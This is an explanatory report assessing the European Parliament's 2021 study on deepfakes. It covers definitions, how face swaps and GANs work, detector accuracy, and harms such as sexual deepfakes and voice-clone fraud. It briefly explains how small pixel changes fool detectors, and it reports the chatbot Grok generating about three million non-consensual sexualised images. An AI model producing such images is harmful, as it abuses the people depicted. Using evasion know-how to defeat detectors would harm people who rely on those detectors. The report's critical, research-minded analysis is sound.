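# The European Parliament's 2021 study "Tackling deepfakes in European policy", co-authored by Linda Nierling: its findings and the evidence behind them

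## The study, its authors and its definition of a deepfake

A deepfake is a recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of AI, with "fake". It comes from an anonymous Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, together with the code for making more. In July 2021 the European Parliament published the study *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021). Its seven authors, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, conclude that deepfakes force society to distrust all recordings more, including genuine ones. They expect that audio and video evidence will have to meet higher standards and that authentic recordings will be easier to discredit.

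### Who commissioned and wrote it

The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA, short for Science and Technology Options Assessment) requested the study. The panel commissions research on new technologies for members of the Parliament. The study is a technology assessment, meaning research that examines the likely effects of a technology on society to inform political decisions. Its authors are solely responsible for the content, which does not represent an official position of the Parliament. They wanted to inform the debate on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021.

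Researchers from four institutes wrote the study. The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands coordinated the project, and Mariëtte van Huijstee, Pieter van Boheemen and Djurre Das worked there. Linda Nierling and Jutta Jahnel came from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Murat Karaboga worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, also in Germany, and Martin Fatun at the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences.

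Nierling studies digital technologies and social change at ITAS and teaches in the Karlsruhe faculty of social sciences and humanities, according to her speaker biography in the Post-Growth Lab's *Technology assessment for the digital transformation*. She has a doctorate in sociology. She joined ITAS in October 2005, according to an older profile, IFZ's *Nierling, Linda*, which lists her fields as changes in work, technology assessment, gender studies and sustainable development.

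The study does not identify who wrote which chapter, so its findings belong to all seven authors, and it is impossible to tell how much is Nierling's own work. The project page, ITAS's *Tackling Deepfakes in the new AI Legislative Framework*, names Jahnel as project leader and Nierling and Leonhard Hennen as team members. It assigns the Karlsruhe team the social, ethical and legal aspects of deepfakes, including the erosion of trust in information. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Deepfakes* (2021) also credits Jahnel with coordinating the institute's contribution. Nierling and Jahnel went on to a second project the same year, ITAS's *Interdisciplinary approaches to deepfakes*, which brought in computer scientists, lawyers and communication researchers.

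### How the authors gathered their evidence

Van Huijstee and colleagues searched four databases of scholarly literature for articles from 2019 to 2021, a narrow window they chose because the term was so new, and then followed up the references in those articles. They added 35 reports by companies, non-profits and public bodies, among them Europol, the EU's police agency, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. To see what people were making, they also looked through YouTube, Reddit, a forum called MrDeepfake and the communities around two popular face-swapping programs. They ran no experiments and did not count deepfakes systematically.

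Nine interviews supplemented the reading. Six took place within four days in January 2021 and covered the technology and its effects. The other three, in March and April, covered law and regulation. In May, three outside reviewers commented on the policy options. The study mentions no outside review of the chapters on technology and harm, which contain most of its factual findings.

A review like this can establish what researchers and practitioners knew or believed in early 2021, and it can combine work from fields whose researchers seldom read each other, in this case image forensics, criminal law and communication research. It cannot establish by itself how common a harm is or whether deepfakes cause it, so its findings on those questions are only as reliable as the sources it cites. The method chapter gives no number for the articles found and no rule for weighing a controlled experiment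 against a company's blog post. Nierling and her co-authors also sorted the articles, by title and abstract, into a chapter structure they had already fixed. This was a practical way to cover a broad subject in a few months, but it probably made unexpected findings less likely. The questions for the January interviews probably had a similar effect, because they mention benefits once and risks, threats and damage repeatedly.

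Some of the experts had also produced evidence that the study uses. Giorgio Patrini co-founded Sensity, the company whose counts of deepfake videos appear in the study. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment wrote the study's main source on financial risk. Justus Thies, then a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, had helped develop one of the techniques it describes for transferring facial expressions. Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam, one of the reviewers, had co-authored one of the experiments on political deepfakes. The policy options under review included a ban on deepfakes in political advertising.

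This overlap was hard to avoid in such a young field, and an annex lists every interviewee and reviewer by name and employer. But an interview adds little support to a report when the expert interviewed also wrote it, because the two count as one source.

### What counts as a deepfake

The study defines a deepfake as audio or visual material that seems authentic, features a person who appears to say or do something they never said or did, and was produced with AI techniques. This excludes text and obvious cartoons. The authors deliberately limited the definition to depictions of people, although they knew that the same technology could fabricate other subjects. The AI requirement separates deepfakes from the much longer history of retouched photographs and film effects.

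A cloned voice meets every part of the definition, even though most people use "deepfake" for video. For example, when someone uses AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and phones an employee to ask for a payment, the audio sounds real and the executive seems to say something they never said.

Under this definition, a deepfake must feature a person. A fake photograph of an explosion next to a government building, with nobody in it, does not qualify, even if AI made it and thousands of people believe it. It belongs to the wider class of synthetic media, which covers artificially made or altered text, sound, images and video. Van Huijstee and colleagues note that the British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wanted to use the term "deepfake" regardless of what a video showed.

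The third case is a genuine video that someone has slowed down with ordinary editing software so that the speaker seems drunk. It shows a person, looks authentic and misrepresents what happened, but it falls outside the definition because it involves no AI. The study does not apply this definition consistently. Its scenario about political deepfakes includes such a video, of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, among its convincing examples. Its scenario about court evidence describes a "cheap fake", a recording altered by simple means, as a less sophisticated variant of a deepfake. These inconsistencies matter because they attribute to deepfakes deception that was achieved by cruder methods.

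Text causes a similar difficulty, because the study has a section on text synthesis and discusses the language model GPT-3 at some length, yet its definition of a deepfake excludes written text. The authors explain that covering only deepfakes would have missed part of the public concern about computerised manipulation, while covering all synthetic media would have made the subject too broad for advice on AI legislation. They therefore chose deepfake video, voice cloning and text synthesis, and looked briefly at 3D animation because its results are so similar. The compromise is reasonable, but it means that some of the harms in the study are harms of synthetic media in general.

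The phrase "seem authentic" is hard to apply because it depends on who is watching. Van Huijstee and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that the same video may convince one audience and not another, because people judge it by context and by what they already know. One of their own examples shows the difficulty. In December 2020 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed a parody of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas message, in which the Queen appeared to perform a TikTok dance. Channel 4 clearly labelled it as a deepfake. Few viewers can have thought it genuine, but a clip without the label might well have fooled somebody. Van Huijstee and colleagues count the broadcast as a deepfake without discussing whether it seemed authentic.

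Nothing in the definition requires an intention to deceive. The experts whom the authors interviewed nevertheless found the word itself negative, and Thies called deepfakes "a poor outgrowth of synthetic media". The study lists a good many harmless or useful applications all the same:

- Film producers can correct a misspoken line or dub an actor into another language. The charity Malaria No More released a video in which David Beckham seems to speak nine languages.
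- Video-conferencing software can rebuild a participant's face from a small stream of instructions, which saves bandwidth, or make the participant appear to look straight into the camera.
- In medicine, a synthetic voice can serve people who cannot speak, and a swapped face can hide a research participant's identity while preserving the expressions that researchers need to see.
- Satire was the benign use that interviewees mentioned most often, and the authors' own scan of video platforms suggested that many non-pornographic deepfakes had a humorous or critical purpose.

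Some items on the list again stretch the definition. For example, the authors count the beauty filters in phone cameras as a basic form of deepfake technology, although smoothing a person's skin does not obviously make them appear to say or do anything. From the whole range of uses, they conclude that the technology is "dual-use", both in the strict sense that it can serve civilian and military purposes and in the broader sense that it can do good and harm. They do not think the good and harm balance, because the malicious uses threaten fundamental rights.

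The legal definition is different. Article 52(3) of the Commission's 2021 proposal applied to any picture, sound recording or video that "appreciably resembles" a real person, object, place, event or other entity and that people would wrongly take to be genuine. The final AI Act is similarly broad, covering imitations of objects, places and events as well as people, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains. Its definition drops the word "appreciably", but under the Commission's guidelines the resemblance must still be appreciable, though not exact, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*. Intent to deceive is irrelevant here too, as the law firm Covington observed of the draft guidelines.

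The Act classifies the cloned voice and the slowed-down video the same way as the study does, since it also covers sound and requires AI. The photograph of the explosion, however, becomes a deep fake under the Act if AI made it and the building is real. A portrait of someone who does not exist may be a deepfake only under the study's definition, because the study lists such face generation among its deepfake techniques, whereas the Act requires a resemblance to something that exists. Anyone comparing the study's findings with figures collected under the Act will therefore need to check which definition the figures use.

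### The policy purpose and the labelling duty

The authors present their policy options without favouring any of them, and group them into five dimensions that follow the life cycle of a deepfake: technology (the companies that build the tools), creation (the people who use them), circulation (the platforms and media that spread the result), target (the person depicted) and audience (those who see or hear it). They think rules for the technology alone would not suffice. A producer can get much the same result from 3D animation, which a law on AI would not cover. A deepfake also sways public opinion only if someone distributes it, and lawmakers can hardly foresee which tools people will use for this purpose. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release, Jahnel went further than the study and argued that regulating the use of deepfakes has to start with platforms and media companies.

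The study criticised the labelling rules in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act because they put the whole duty on the users of AI systems and none on the makers, gave no guidance on what a label should look like, and allowed broad exceptions for art and free expression. Much of this has since changed. Since 2 August 2026, deployers, the Act's term for professional users of AI systems, have had to label deepfakes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Providers must also mark synthetic content in a form that machines can read, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Artistic works now carry a lighter duty, Covington notes, but not a full exemption. Guidance on labels comes partly from a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling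 AI-generated content* (2026). An amendment to the Act also prohibits AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, and its grace period ended on the same day in December. This comes close to the study's option of banning certain applications outright. Shortly before the labelling duty began, experts warned in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026) that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. Better drafting also cannot remove an objection from 2021, that people who make deepfakes anonymously to harm someone will not label them, and that a label on a sexual deepfake does little for the person it shows.

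## Making and detecting deepfakes: the technical literature

Viewers, platforms and courts also need ways to recognise an unlabelled fake. The signs they can find depend on how it was made. In an annex, van Huijstee and colleagues describe the two methods that dominated in 2021, the autoencoder and the generative adversarial network (GAN).

### How the programs worked in 2021

Face-swapping programs typically used an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The study's annex explains how such a program learns which features of a face move together, but it leaves out the step that exchanges one person for another. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, supply it. Suppose someone wants to put Anna's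 face into a video of Ben:

1. The program finds the face in every frame of both people's footage, crops it and aligns it.
2. It trains one encoder on both faces, together with two decoders, one that rebuilds only Anna and one that rebuilds only Ben. Because both people share the encoder, its numbers mostly describe things that any face has, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder adds the features of its own person.
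3. The program encodes a frame of Ben and passes the numbers to Anna's decoder, which produces Anna's face with Ben's expression.
4. It blends this face into the original frame, then repeats the last two steps for the rest of the video.

Every new pair of people needed new training, which took a long time.

A GAN can produce the face of a person who does not exist. Its generator turns random numbers into a picture. Its discriminator receives a mix of generated pictures and real photographs and estimates how likely each is to be real. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better and the generator to produce pictures that get higher estimates. Over many rounds the pictures come to resemble the photographs, ideally until the discriminator can only guess which are real.

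Van Huijstee and colleagues infer from this contest that better detection leads to better fakes, and they name better image forensics, the detection of manipulated pictures, as one of three developments behind the breakthrough in deepfakes. This seems overstated. A discriminator is not a published forensic tool but a network that learns together with its generator, and the face swap described above has no discriminator. Builders of fakes and builders of detectors do study each other's work, but that contest is slower and much less automatic.

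The study lists five visual techniques: changing a facial expression, morphing two faces into one, replacing a face, generating a new face, and controlling a whole body like a puppet.

Voice cloning grew out of ordinary text-to-speech software. Older systems joined recorded fragments of speech, which sounded robotic and required a new set of recordings for every voice. Newer systems build a model of a voice, and by 2021 a few minutes of speech could be enough to build one that could pronounce any text. A convincing fake also needs words that suit the speaker, which text synthesis can supply. The study's main example is GPT-3, which had learned from a very large body of text how words follow one another. Researchers at OpenAI, the American company that built it, reported that people had difficulty distinguishing its news articles from those written by humans.

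### The technical forecast

"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" predicted that by mid-2026 deepfakes could be made live, they would need much less input data, and everyday software would include deepfake functions. All three predictions have come true, though not always for the reasons the study gave.

*Tackling deepfakes in European policy* predicted that 5G networks would make live deepfakes possible by connecting users to powerful computers elsewhere. But Face2Face, a program from 2016, could already transfer one person's expressions to another in real time on ordinary hardware, as Rössler and colleagues note. Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that became popular in 2024, swaps a face into a webcam picture on the user's own computer, so 5G probably mattered little. The most realistic video generators are still too slow for live use. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran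 three whose code anyone can download, and a single clip took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate on a data-centre chip.

The study's prediction about inputs was accurate. It pointed to early systems that needed one picture or a few seconds of audio. Deep-Live-Cam needs one photograph, and Shykula and colleagues used a single frame of real video to make convincing clips of people speaking. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which imitates a speaker's voice from a three-second recording.

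The study also predicted that mainstream software would absorb the functions of popular face-editing apps. This has happened, and general-purpose assistants now have them too. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) made some of the fake portraits for their experiment in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* by typing requests into ChatGPT.

The forecast missed the replacement of its two core methods. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up step by step, usually following a written description. Diffusion models, and chat systems that can also produce pictures, have largely replaced GANs. General video generators now create a whole scene, whereas a face swap alters an existing one. The study's list of drivers and trends mentions none of this. It includes 3D sensors in phones as an expected source of data on people's faces, but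 the seven generators in *DF26* worked from text or a single frame. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI researchers had reported only in May 2021 that diffusion models could beat GANs at making images. It still matters for the rest of the study's technical chapter, because much of the detection research reviewed there concerned altered faces.

### What detectors look for

A detector is software that classifies a recording as genuine or fake, and most detectors use traces that the production process leaves. People in early deepfakes blinked too rarely. A face-swapping program alters each frame separately, so the head or lips may jump between frames. The edge of the inserted face may also be blurred. The pixels of a camera chip differ slightly in sensitivity, so every picture the camera takes contains the same faint pattern of noise, which manipulation often disturbs. For audio,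 software can search for signs of a live voice, or for artefacts that a person speaking into a microphone would not produce, although a poor telephone line makes this less reliable.

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, sort such cues into two levels. High-level cues, such as blinking or a politician's mannerisms, are meaningful to people. Low-level cues are pixel patterns that can expose a fake that looks perfect, but detectors that use them often fail on unfamiliar or resized material. Some cues have also lost their relevance. For example, a video generated from scratch has no seam between a real head and an inserted face.

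### Known datasets and new fakes

The study warns that a detector that scores well on a known collection of deepfakes may not perform well on new ones. It gives the example of FaceForensics++, which it describes as containing 1.8 million samples. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains that these samples are single images from only about a thousand videos. The collection is therefore less varied than 1.8 million unrelated images would be.

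On their own test videos, Rössler and colleagues' best detector classified 99.4% of uncompressed images correctly. They then built a harder test of 700 images with unknown resizing and compression, picking frames that looked difficult, and accuracy fell to 78.3%. This supports the warning only in part, because the harder test used the same manipulation methods as the training data. A 2020 detector described by Carlini and Farid is evidence against the warning, because it learned from the output of a single GAN and still recognised images from ten other generators.

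Later field tests settled the matter in the study's favour. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Three freely available video detectors had averaged 0.93 on the data their developers used, and they averaged 0.55 on the new material. The audio detectors fell from almost 1 to 0.51 and the image detectors from 0.97 to 0.54. (The paper's abstract gives the fall for video as 50%, but the figures in its own table work out at about 41%.)

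Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 from seven companies, including Sensity. The best reached an accuracy of 78% for video, 82% for images and 89% for audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers labelled a clip of unclear origin fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Overall, though, the test was harder than everyday use, since people seldom flag a video that is obviously real or fake.

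*DF26* extends the comparison to 2026. Shykula and colleagues matched 271 real clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 clips from seven recent generators. They tested nine detectors from 2025 and 2026, all trained on FaceForensics++, which was seven years old by then. One detector had an AUC of 0.94 on a recent collection of altered faces but 0.50 on the new clips, where the best of the nine scored 0.70. The test included no commercial detectors, so it does not establish how well the best available product would do.

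### Small changes, compression and filters

According to the study, even simple modifications can make a detector much less reliable. One of its sources is Carlini and Farid, who attacked a detector with an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they reduced the AUC to 0.0005 through changes that a viewer would not notice. A score this far below 0.5 means that the detector ranked nearly every fake as more genuine than the real photographs. Without access, they still reduced it to 0.22. One of their examples was the profile picture of Andrew Walz, a US congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old. The detector rated the original picture 87% likely to be fake and the altered one 99% likely to be real. They also made the detector classify genuine photographs as fake, but this took larger changes.

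The altered pictures do look "simple", but the attacks were less so, because the strongest required knowledge of the detector that outsiders seldom have. The evidence is also rather old. Other researchers have since extended the attacks to more detectors, but the survey *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) notes that these experiments did not cover the more modern ones. Ordinary editing can also make detectors less accurate. In Chandra and colleagues' test, background music reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, even after the researchers had retrained them on similar material.

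The study's point about compression is well supported. Social media and chat apps compress uploaded files, which removes fine detail. The accuracy of Rössler and colleagues' best detector fell from 99.4% to 97.5% with light compression and to 85.5% with heavy compression. The accuracy of a detector that used hand-picked statistical features fell from 97.6% to 56.4%, little better than guessing. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most freely available detectors.

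Van Huijstee and colleagues add that phone cameras often apply filters by default, which in their view nullifies "the very notion of the existence of an authentic image". They give no source for this, and the conclusion goes too far, because a phone that smooths somebody's skin has still recorded an event that took place. The filters do create a practical problem, because genuine pictures now contain some of the processing traces that detectors treat as suspicious.

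### Rare fakes and false alarms

The study's section on the limits of detection doesn't mention that when deepfakes are rare, most of the videos a detector flags may be genuine, even if it copes with new fakes. Suppose people upload a million videos to a platform, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It would flag 900 deepfakes and 49,950 genuine videos. Fewer than 2% of the flagged videos would be fake, so a moderator would have to watch more than 50 on average to find one. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine videos, it would still flag about 11 of them for every fake it caught.

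The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 100,000 of the million videos were fake, the first detector would catch 90,000 and wrongly flag 45,000, so two out of three flags would be correct. Carlini and Farid allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% in some of their measurements and remarked that this was high, given how few images were synthetic in 2020. Synthetic images have become much more common since then, but most of them are harmless, so the first calculation still applies to a platform searching for the harmful ones. One of the policy options in the European Parliament study would oblige platforms to run detection software. The arithmetic supports the study's condition that a person should oversee each decision to remove content.

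### Does every detector expire?

A deepfake detector fails when fakes change in a way that removes the traces it uses, and whether this happens depends on what people do. The record so far gives some support to the view that detectors work only for a limited time, because those trained on the fakes of 2019 are close to useless against the generators of 2026. Some people conclude from the contest between makers and detectors that this is true by definition, but old programs stay in circulation and their output remains detectable. Many makers of deepfakes also have no reason to care about detectors, for instance if they want to humiliate somebody and do not need the video to pass as genuine.

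Retraining can also restore much of what a detector has lost, but nobody can yet predict which new material will help. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one freely available generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data, but did not improve for the fourth. Retraining on a second generator made almost no difference overall, and retraining on a third made the results slightly worse.

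A better argument for pessimism is that if generators come to reproduce every statistical property of real recordings, detectors will have no trace left to find, however often they are updated. Current generators have not reached this point. Even if they do, investigators could compare a video with other footage of the same event or trace it to its first appearance, as Chandra and colleagues did to establish which of their items were fake. The evidence supports the study's advice to monitor the technology and keep updating detection systems, whether or not this pessimism is justified. The study's more controversial option is to restrict access to the best detectors so that makers of fakes cannot adapt to them. This would probably be less effective than intended, because Carlini and Farid's attack worked without such access, and it would leave journalists and the public without the tools.

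### How well people do

According to the study, trained people can inspect small numbers of recordings but cannot keep up with the volume that circulates online. The study contains little about how well untrained viewers detect deepfakes. In Rössler and colleagues' experiment, 143 people, mostly computer science students, correctly classified 72% of uncompressed images and 61% of heavily compressed ones.

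In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and felt equally confident about both. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged audio clips, and the typical participant was right about 67% of the time. Participants judged real speech less accurately than most kinds of fake speech, so many of their mistakes came from doubting genuine voices.

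*DF26* has the most discouraging figures. Participants recognised only 52.6% of the generated clips as fake, which Shykula and colleagues call barely above chance. Their subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is too strong, because the same participants called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two percentages would have been about equal. The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3. When it worked from a single frame, participants called 25% of its clips fake, almost the same rate as for real clips. Several detectors did comparatively well on those clips, which suggests that software and people rely on different cues.

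Newer fakes are not always harder to spot. When Guo and colleagues showed 524 people faces from five generators, accuracy depended strongly on the generator but was not consistently lower for newer ones. Training people to recognise typical flaws, such as hair that merges with skin, improved their accuracy in most conditions. When 342 participants took another test five months later, their accuracy had not declined significantly. This supports the Parliament study's suggestion that training can help, although the training will need updating as the flaws change.

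### Registers and watermarks

The study also discusses two ways to prove that a recording is genuine. The first is a register of original recordings, perhaps on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Attackers could target the ledger, and users would have to trust whoever ran it. The main problem is that every phone and program that plays a video would need a connection to the register, which the authors consider hardly feasible. The second is a watermark in the file itself, which a camera chip could add. The authors raise no technical objection to watermarks, but they warn that authentication systems in general could endanger whistleblowers and journalists and hinder private citizens who film events.

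Developers have since avoided the central register. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a file carries a signed record of its origin and edits. In 2023 Leica began selling a camera that signs its photographs this way. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into images from its generators, and the AI Act now requires other providers to mark their output too. But the problem the study raised about the connection to the viewer remains, because an app has to check and display the record, and a screenshot or an upload can remove it.

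Marking also works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. The commercial clips in *DF26* had no visible watermarks, though they may have contained invisible ones. People who download a generator and run it themselves can often switch the marking off. A valid record is useful evidence that a recording is genuine, but a missing record proves very little because most genuine recordings also lack one.

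## Harm to individuals and organisations: counts and reported cases

A sexual deepfake, which shows a person naked or in a sexual act without their consent, can humiliate that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. A phone call in a cloned voice does harm only if it fools the listener. Better detection would therefore prevent some of the harms in the Parliament's study but not others.

### Three kinds of harm and three levels

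Van Huijstee and colleagues sort the risks into psychological harm (such as bullying, defamation and blackmail with sexual images, known as sextortion), financial harm (such as fraud, identity theft and stock-price manipulation) and societal harm (such as damage to elections and the courts). They also classify harm by whether it affects individuals, groups or organisations, or society.

"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" adapted this scheme from a table that Aengus Collins published in 2019. Collins combined three impacts (reputational, financial and "manipulation of decision-making") with the same three levels. Its authors found the third impact too narrow and replaced it with societal harm. They also moved the levels into a separate diagram, because a single deepfake usually does damage at several levels.

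The table's categories are somewhat inconsistent, because "psychological" and "financial" describe kinds of damage while "societal" describes who suffers it. Extortion and loss of trust each appear under two headings, so the table works as a checklist, but anyone who used it to count harms would count some of them twice. It also does not separate harms that had already occurred from those the authors only thought plausible. They say only that the second group is mainly societal.

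The study uses the term "cascading impact" for harm that starts with one person and spreads to a group or organisation and then to society. In its invented example, a journalist who has written about a corruption scandal learns from a friend that a pornographic video of her is circulating. Somebody has copied her face onto another person's body. She is humiliated and her reputation is damaged. Her family may feel humiliated too and fear for her safety. Readers who now doubt her integrity may stop buying her newspaper. If such attacks push journalists out of public debate, politicians face less scrutiny, which affects people who have never heard of the video.

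The first step of this cascade has happened. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was the target of such a video in 2018 and said it was meant to silence her. The study gives no example of a newspaper that lost readers this way, and it argues for the effect on public debate without documenting it. *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, provides some later support. It cites research by HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. But this figure covers all kinds of digital violence, and we don't know how many of the women left.

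### How many deepfakes are sexual

The study reports that 90% to 95% of all deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that about 90% of those target women. A later chapter puts the first figure at "over 95%". Both versions cite the same blog post, Patrini's *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019), which is the foreword to Ajder, Patrini and colleagues' *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by Deeptrace, later renamed Sensity. The foreword gives 96% and no percentage for women. According to the full report, women made up 100% of the people shown on the five pornographic sites it analysed. The study's lower figures may come from a later estimate by the company, but it cites no such estimate.

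Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos in June and July 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, and 622 were on YouTube and three other video platforms. The search was much more thorough for pornography than for anything else. On YouTube, the researchers looked only at channels that published mostly deepfakes, because searching for "deepfake" returned too many videos about the subject. They left out Reddit and used only English-language sources. They would have missed a political deepfake on an ordinary YouTube channel or in a private chat group.

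This probably makes 96% too high, but only a very large number of missed videos would change the conclusion. If the researchers had overlooked 5,000 non-pornographic deepfakes, the pornographic share would still have been about 71%. More importantly, they counted only videos, so the figure excludes voice clones and still pictures, and it does not measure how many people became targets or how much they suffered.

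The gender figure is based on 7,144 videos from the five pornographic sites, according to Vice. The researchers took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database mainly of well-known people. They concluded that 99% of the targets worked in entertainment. The method partly explains this result, because a private person without an entry would have had no profession to record. The absence of men is harder to explain this way, since Wikidata lists many men.

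A year later the same company found many targets who were private individuals. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creators took the website down within days, but copies spread, and one of them probably powered a free bot on the messaging service Telegram. The study says this bot had targeted over 100,000 women. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, actually counted 104,852 pictures in two public channels and used that count as an estimate of the number of women.

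The estimate is too high if some women appeared in several pictures, but it also leaves out every picture that users kept or shared privately. The company thought the true number was probably much higher, and BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* reports that users had uploaded photographs of more than 680,000 women. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70% of users said they were interested in private individuals and 16% in celebrities.

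The bot worked only on pictures of women. The study quotes Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, who called such applications "gendered by design". This is accurate for undressing software whose developers trained it on women's bodies. Face-swapping programs also work on men, so the lack of men on the 2019 sites probably reflects what the makers and viewers of the videos wanted.

### Members of parliament

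Unlike these two counts, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) covers a defined group of people, members of parliament, so it can show how much greater the risk is for a woman than for a man in the same position. For the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such sites, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, Shultz found that the odds of being linked to such a site were 33 times higher for women.

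Shultz and colleagues then searched 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 46 women, about one in six, and four men. These totals include everyone whose name turned up in connection with such a site, whether or not a fake image existed:

| What the search found | Number of MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page, with the person's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing app | 22 |
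| Another active page about the person, raw material or a request for a deepfake | 11 |
| A search result whose content had disappeared or perhaps never existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that had since gone offline, for example after a seizure | 26 |

The rows add up to more than 50 because some MEPs appear in several. All eight MEPs with a live image were women. In the national parliaments, the researchers found fake images or videos of 38 people, according to Rochel (2026), *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*. That headline, which translates as "At least 147 members of parliament became targets of sexualised deepfakes", overstates the evidence, because some of the 147 may never have appeared in one.

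The method can both overcount and undercount. When Shultz tested it with 100 invented names, seven matched real performers in pornography, so the results depend on how carefully the researchers removed such coincidences. A search of websites also cannot find an image that somebody made on their own computer and sent to a few friends. The gender gap is unlikely to be an artefact and is probably even wider for actual images, because eight of the nine men appeared only in search results with no content behind them.

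Among the women, ministers and party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. This supports the study's concern that sexual deepfakes could discredit women in public life. Shultz also found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes, and attributed this to poor enforcement. The comparison is weak evidence for or against such laws, because a national law can do little about a website abroad.

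### Grok and the ban on "nudifier" apps

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited by Shultz, estimates that in January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, generated about three million sexualised deepfakes of people who had not consented, including 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" may also include pictures that stop short of nudity. Even so, the scale is new, as users of the Telegram bot had needed more than a year to upload photographs of some 680,000 women. The study had predicted that mainstream software would take on the functions of specialised deepfake apps, which in Grok's case included making sexualised images of people without their consent.

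The AI Act's ban on "nudifier" apps was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Rochel, so it is too early to judge what it achieves. Shultz and colleagues recommended in October that it also cover gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download. Covering misuse matters because a ban on selling or offering a tool does not remove the copies people already have. Rochel reports that 119 MEPs warned in an open letter that a ban that exists only on paper protects nobody, and asked for clear rules and properly funded authorities.

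### The cloned voice of a chief executive

The study's main example of fraud is a transfer of "243.000 British pounds" to a Hungarian bank account. According to the study, the attacker posed as the chief executive of a British energy firm and asked "the firm's chief" to pay. Both the currency and the impersonated person are wrong. According to the original press report, The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the loss was €220,000 ($243,000), and the caller deceived the British firm's chief executive by imitating the head of its German parent company. The study's source, Bateman's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (2020), has the correct version.

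The caller asked for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and paid. The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the executive became suspicious and did not pay again. The money from the first payment had already been transferred to Mexico and elsewhere.

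Nobody has published proof that the voice was synthetic. The claim comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert cloned his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. Ajder and colleagues noted in 2019 that no recording of the call had emerged, and Bateman wrote only that the criminals "apparently" used voice cloning. A skilled human impersonator could have made the call instead. The study does not mention this uncertainty, although the case is its only specific example of financial loss.

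### Which other schemes had happened by 2021

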